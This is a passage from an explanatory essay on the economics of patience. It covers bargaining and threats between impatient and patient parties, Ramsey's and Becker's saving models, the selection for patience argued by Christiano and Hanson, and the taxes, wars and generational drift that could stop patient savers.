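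| If they reach no agreement | Impatient party gets | Patient party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its half | 50% | 50% |
| Impatient party carries out its threat | 49.998% | 2.4% |

If the threat were carried out, the impatient party would lose almost nothing and the patient party nearly everything. If the patient party believes the threat and can't stop it, it should accept any deal that leaves it with more than 2.4%. As Forethought's essay on compromise points out, the outcome of bargaining depends on what would happen without an agreement, and here the impatient party chooses what would happen.

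Even if an impatient party could dictate the terms, its impatience would leave it with little use for anything after year 1,000. Giving it the entire first millennium would leave the patient party with about 90% of what it values, and a party that counts a billion years equally would lose only a millionth. The losses could be much larger if the impatient party demanded something other than time, such as all the starting capital or permission to run a large extinction risk. It might also have allies with unlimited wants, who could pay it to make threats on their behalf.

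Patient parties have bargaining power too. In a ten-year stalemate, the party with a 2% rate loses about 18% of the value it places on its future, while the party with a 0.01% rate loses about 0.1%. The patient party could also threaten the next few decades, which are a small part of the future it values. But its values may rule this out, because people who care equally about every generation also care about the present one. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

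They worry even more about threats that somebody carries out. In their example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Unlike an ordinary trade, which leaves both sides better off by their own values, a threat can leave its target worse off than if the two had never met. On many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. Even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could then cancel most of the future's value.

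Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. They think preventing threats is worth considerable effort and expense, but they aren't sure that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

For a party that values each of the next billion years equally, a 1% chance that somebody destroys the future is as bad as losing ten million years. Handing over the first 1,000 years to avoid that risk would be a much smaller loss. But if patient parties give in to whoever can credibly threaten the year one million, other groups will have a reason to acquire the same power and to claim that they don't care about it either.

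## Whether patient savers come to own most resources

An impatient party can lose the far future just by spending its wealth faster than a more patient party does, without signing a contract or giving in to a threat. If both continue for long enough, the patient party ends up owning nearly everything.

### A saver who starts with a millionth

Suppose two parties live off their investments and earn the same return, r. Both have logarithmic utility, so each spends a share of its wealth every year equal to its pure rate of time preference, δ, and its wealth grows at r − δ. If δ is 2% for the impatient party and 0.01% for the patient one, the patient party's wealth grows faster by 1.99 percentage points a year, whatever r is.

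If the patient party starts with a millionth of the other's wealth, it draws level after

ln(1,000,000) / 0.0199 = 694 years

and owns 99% of their combined wealth about 230 years later. Here is how long it takes to draw level from other starting points and against other rivals:

| Impatient party's rate | Starting with a hundredth | With a millionth | With a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 231 years | 694 years | 1,388 years |
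| 1% | 465 years | 1,396 years | 2,791 years |
| 0.1% | 5,117 years | 15,351 years | 30,701 years |

Whether the impatient party gets poorer depends on the rate of return. At 3%, its wealth grows about 1,000-fold in 694 years, while the patient party's grows a billionfold. At 1%, the impatient party has only a thousandth of its wealth left by then. The patient party catches up in the same year in both cases.

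The patient party's consumption lags far behind its wealth. In year 694, it owns half of everything but consumes only 0.5% of what the two parties consume together. It doesn't consume as much as the impatient party until about year 960. If the parties traded claims on future resources instead, consumption would be divided in the same way. A patient party that owned a millionth of every year's resources could buy the larger share of each year after about 960. But it would own those claims from the day of the sale, whereas a saver has to protect its wealth and stay patient for centuries.

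The wait also depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. If η is 2 instead of 1, the gap between the two growth rates halves and the saver needs 1,388 years. If both value resources linearly, patience makes no difference to their shares until r falls below 2%, when the impatient one spends all it has and the patient one owns whatever is left.

### Ramsey's two classes and Becker's single owner

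In the example, saving never lowers the return. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked where the process ends if saving does lower the return. He imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant rate of pure time preference. Labour is fixed, so the capital stock determines both total income and the interest rate. No family can survive below a certain income, and some higher income is enough for bliss, the highest attainable welfare.

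A family whose pure rate is below the interest rate keeps saving until it reaches bliss. If its rate is higher than the interest rate, it runs down its capital and then borrows until it can barely survive after paying the interest. In the end there are two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The interest rate settles where the economy produces just enough for both. If 40 families out of 100 have rates below it, bliss requires ten units of income per family, and survival requires one, total income must be 460 units.

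Becker (1980) derived a more extreme division in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In his model, no income is enough for bliss, and households can't borrow against their future wages. As long as the return on capital exceeds the lowest pure rate in the economy, the most patient household saves more, which pushes the return down. The economy settles only when the return equals that household's rate. Everybody else is too impatient to hold any capital at that return, so the most patient household owns all of it and the others live on their wages.

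This outcome depends only on which household is most patient. A household with a rate of 0.011% would lose all its capital to one with a rate of 0.01%. In Ramsey's model, several families can share the capital because each stops wanting more once it reaches bliss.

Neither result shows that patient savers would soon own most resources. Ramsey thought this might take centuries or never quite happen, and later economists found versions of Becker's model in which capital keeps rising and falling in a two-period cycle. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing about their heirs. They start work with no capital, spend their savings on an annuity, and leave nothing behind. Patient people still save more than others during their lives, but their wealth doesn't build up across generations. Patient savers therefore come to own most resources only if a family, an institution or a movement can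 stay patient for many generations.

### Why competition might select for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that something like this will happen well beyond financial markets. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they eventually want to do with them, so natural selection doesn't necessarily reward selfishness, though people often assume it does. If one person hopes to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, both will compete for resources first, because making people happy right away would let the rival take over the universe.

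On this view, selection favors patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care about the government of the next century may use their political influence on that instead of on winning today. Christiano expects that the most influential people in 1,000 years will be those who today cared about what would happen then. He calls this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future, although he accepts that something could block the process indefinitely.

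Christiano thinks patient savers don't already own most resources because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and parents can't reliably pass on their values. A foundation has the same problem, because it can only grow by hiring people, and their values gradually make its own more like everyone else's. He thinks machine intelligence could change this by letting one generation choose the values of the next.

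The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar prediction in *Long Views Are Coming*. Farmers had to learn to plan a year ahead. Modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years, but they fail badly at anything much longer. Hanson expects competition to favour nations, firms, religions and families that learn to plan further ahead. He calls the date when the dominant ones start taking a long view "Long View Day", and considers it one of the most important dates in the future. Reaching it doesn't require coordination, because each group benefits from improving its own planning.

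Hanson thinks poor incentives are a large part of what stands in the way of long-term planning. A failed five-year plan can ruin a career, but someone who makes a bad fifty-year plan may retire comfortably before anybody finds out. One remedy he suggests is prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. He also considers letting investment organisations reinvest everything they earn, free from close human control, so that those with longer views outgrow the rest. He is uneasy about creating powerful organisations that don't want what living people want, but fears that otherwise ordinary human impatience will leave the future neglected forever.

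### Stars that only patient investors would pay for

Patient savers need something to invest in after they have built up the solar system. Other stars could offer an enormous return. A ten-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun gives off in about 12 nanoseconds. Even if the whole mission took a million times as much energy, a star like the Sun would produce more than a billion times the mission's total in a year.

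Investors at home can't use most of that energy, but machines at the star could use it for research and send the results back by radio. Suppose they need ten years to build their equipment after they arrive. For each unit invested, the results must then be worth at least this much to investors who require different yearly returns:

| Mission | 7% | 3% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star at 10% of light speed (57 years) | 54 | 5.5 | 1.01 |
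| Nearest star at 1% of light speed (439 years) | 2 × 10¹³ | 520,000 | 1.04 |
| Star 1,000 light-years away at 10% of light speed (about 11,000 years) | 5 × 10³³⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴³ | 3 |

A fairly fast mission to the nearest star might attract ordinary investors, but only a very patient investor would fund one to a star 1,000 light-years away. Patient investors could therefore come to own most of the galaxy without outbidding anyone, because no one else would want to send ships that far.

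Somebody also has to protect the investors' claim to what the settlers find. If the settlers keep it all and trade with the solar system, everyone at home benefits from the new trading partner, but whoever paid for the mission gets no special reward. Each investor would then prefer to let somebody else pay. A patient government might still fund the mission, and so might people who want to travel on the ship.

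### Whether high returns reveal impatience

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson says the strongest evidence that patient institutions don't already own most of the world is that returns on investment have long been well above economic growth. Any long-lived group could exploit the difference. If returns are 5% and growth is 2%, a fund that starts at a millionth of the economy's yearly output and reinvests everything would match that output after about 460 years. Hanson asks why today's nations and religions don't save more.

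One possible reason is genetic. A child shares half its parent's genes, so evolution may have led parents to value spending on the next generation about half as much as spending on themselves. Over a generation of 25 years, that implies a discount rate of 2.8% a year, which Hanson considers a reasonable match for actual returns. The match is loose, since generations of 20 and 30 years would give 3.5% and 2.3%. A commenter objects that ageing explains most of the effect, arguing that people give to their children instead of saving for themselves because they expect to grow old, and that this would also be true of a species whose offspring shared all their parents' genes.

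Hanson leans towards a different explanation, that cultures haven't yet learned to make long-term plans in general. They do invest for the long run in a few areas, such as teaching their beliefs to the young, where managers have no pile of money to steal or waste. About 8% of world output goes into projects that cost over a billion dollars each, and these usually cost more than they are worth. A group that has learned not to trust grand plans may save little even if it cares a lot about its distant future.

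Market returns don't directly reveal δ. As Ramsey pointed out, anyone who can borrow and lend at a rate r will discount money at r, even with no pure time preference.

The return also depends on growth and η, so Nordhaus's figures fit a pure rate of either 3% or zero. Comparing returns with growth therefore measures impatience only if η is 1. Insecurity also raises returns, because a perfectly patient investor who faces a 2% yearly chance of confiscation requires about two percentage points more than one who doesn't.

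Even if all these effects were small, high returns might only mean that patient savers haven't finished accumulating capital. In Ramsey's theory, the present interest rate depends mainly on how scarce capital is, and it can stay far above the rate savers require in the long run. The lack of ancient funds that dominate the economy is better evidence, but wars, taxes and bad managers may explain it more than pure time preference does.

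### When machines can do all the work

Becker's impatient households keep their wages, but *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes a future in which wages would matter little. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, wasteful heirs or redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because production has required both workers and machines, so when the rich accumulated more capital, wages rose and returns on capital fell.

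Full automation would remove that correction. If machines can replace workers in producing everything people value, adding capital no longer creates a shortage of people to operate it. Returns can stay high, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital approaches 100%. Families that spend their inheritance could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to people who start out rich, save the most, take suitable risks, and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. Patel has said that the descendants of today's "most patient and sophisticated" AI investors would then control all the galaxies.

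Large investors can also earn higher returns, because they can hire better advisers and buy into private companies that are closed to everybody else. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Higher returns for the rich could cancel the whole advantage of patience in the opening example. Suppose the rich impatient party earns 5% and the poor patient one earns 3%. The impatient party's wealth then grows at 3% a year and the patient party's at 2.99%, so the patient party, who starts with a millionth of the wealth, would never catch up.

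The right attitude to risk is close to the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% each year. Its average gain is 5% a year, so a patient person who values wealth linearly would put everything into it. But a gain and a loss together turn 100 into 80, and after a century with equal numbers of each, only about a seventy-thousandth of the money is left. An investor following the Kelly rule would put in one-sixth of their wealth each year and keep the rest safe, and their wealth would typically grow by 0.4% a year. Patient people who care only about expected value may therefore lose out to equally patient people who are more cautious.

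One commenter on the essay doubts that patient humans would end up owning anything. He expects AIs to understand new forms of capital better than their human owners do, which would reduce the human share to roughly zero.

### What could stop patient savers

If the government taxed everyone's wealth at the same rate and spent the money itself, patient savers would still come to own nearly everything, because the tax would lower both parties' growth equally and leave the gap of 1.99 points unchanged. Redistributing the money can prevent this. If a 2% yearly wealth tax pays for equal grants to both parties, and each still spends its pure rate times its current wealth, the patient party's share settles at about 71%.

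Trammell and Patel favour steeply progressive taxes on capital and large inheritances. They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year. American foundations already have to spend 5% a year, but they could obey this rule and keep growing if returns were many times higher. Trammell and Patel expect that if governments capped inequality, the future would belong to whoever has the most children.

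Taxing capital requires countries to cooperate, because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for the investor to have twice as much there as in the other country, but at a 100% return it takes only a year. Factories in space might be outside every country's jurisdiction, so people who invest in distant stars could be the hardest to tax.

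Wars and confiscation are a greater danger to a saver who needs 694 years. With a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, the chance of lasting that long is about one in 1,000. With a 0.5% yearly chance, it is still only 3%. Ramsey called the destruction of savings by wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected. If a thousand separate trusts each faced an independent 1% yearly risk, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one survived, and that one might come to own most resources if its rivals stayed impatient.

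Each new generation also has to remain patient. Ramsey assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. A period of 694 years spans about 28 generations of 25 years. If each generation has a 90% chance of continuing the plan, the plan has a 5% chance of lasting the whole period. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to 75%. Family trusts can keep heirs from spending the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to spread. AI managers might be easier to bind to a policy than human trustees.

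Forethought warns that saving may also be too slow. If people decided in 100 years who owns the stars, a saver who started with a millionth of the other party's wealth would have only seven millionths. After 300 years, the saver would have about 400 millionths. The delay matters less if nobody can settle the question early. Even if the saver's wealth grew only 0.01 percentage points a year faster, it would catch up within about 138,000 years, which is short compared with the millions of years it would take to reach other galaxies.

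### What patient owners might want

Patient savers don't necessarily have good aims, but Christiano is optimistic because he thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly similar to his own altruistic ones. He guesses that a compromise between everybody's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than what he would choose, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

Neil Crawford of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, disagrees. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing groups change:

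dx/dt = x · (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. If patient altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.1 while impatient people spread at 1, the altruists eventually take over. (They reach 5% after about 17 time steps by this equation, although Crawford gives seven.)

He then adds fanatics, who also care intensely about the distant future. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everyone else. The altruists grow to just over 20% and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford argues that nobody knows which patient group would spread fastest, and that fanatical ones have often grown quickly in times of fear and crisis. He doesn't claim that any fanatical group would stay ahead forever.

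Crawford also doubts that patient people will have more influence than impatient ones. People who care about the far future may hesitate to take drastic steps because they worry about unforeseen consequences and aren't sure their values are right. Somebody with short-term goals may reshape institutions for their own benefit and affect everyone for centuries without meaning to. This is a good objection to the claim that patience always brings power, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of saving, so an impatient party can damage the far future and still end up owning very little of it.

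Forethought agrees that saving and having more children might favour people who don't discount, but points out that these people could be patient out of self-interest. For example, someone may want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Being rich also doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

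Even well-meaning patient owners might not be free to do what they want. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson notes that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can spend them making art and falling in love, without needing to work or eat, while someone who cares about the next ten years has to keep a job. Over much longer periods, even a small disadvantage against a rival can be fatal. Patient parties that are still competing with one another may therefore have to spend much of their wealth on staying ahead, and the more they spend on what they value, the faster they fall behind rivals who postpone such spending.
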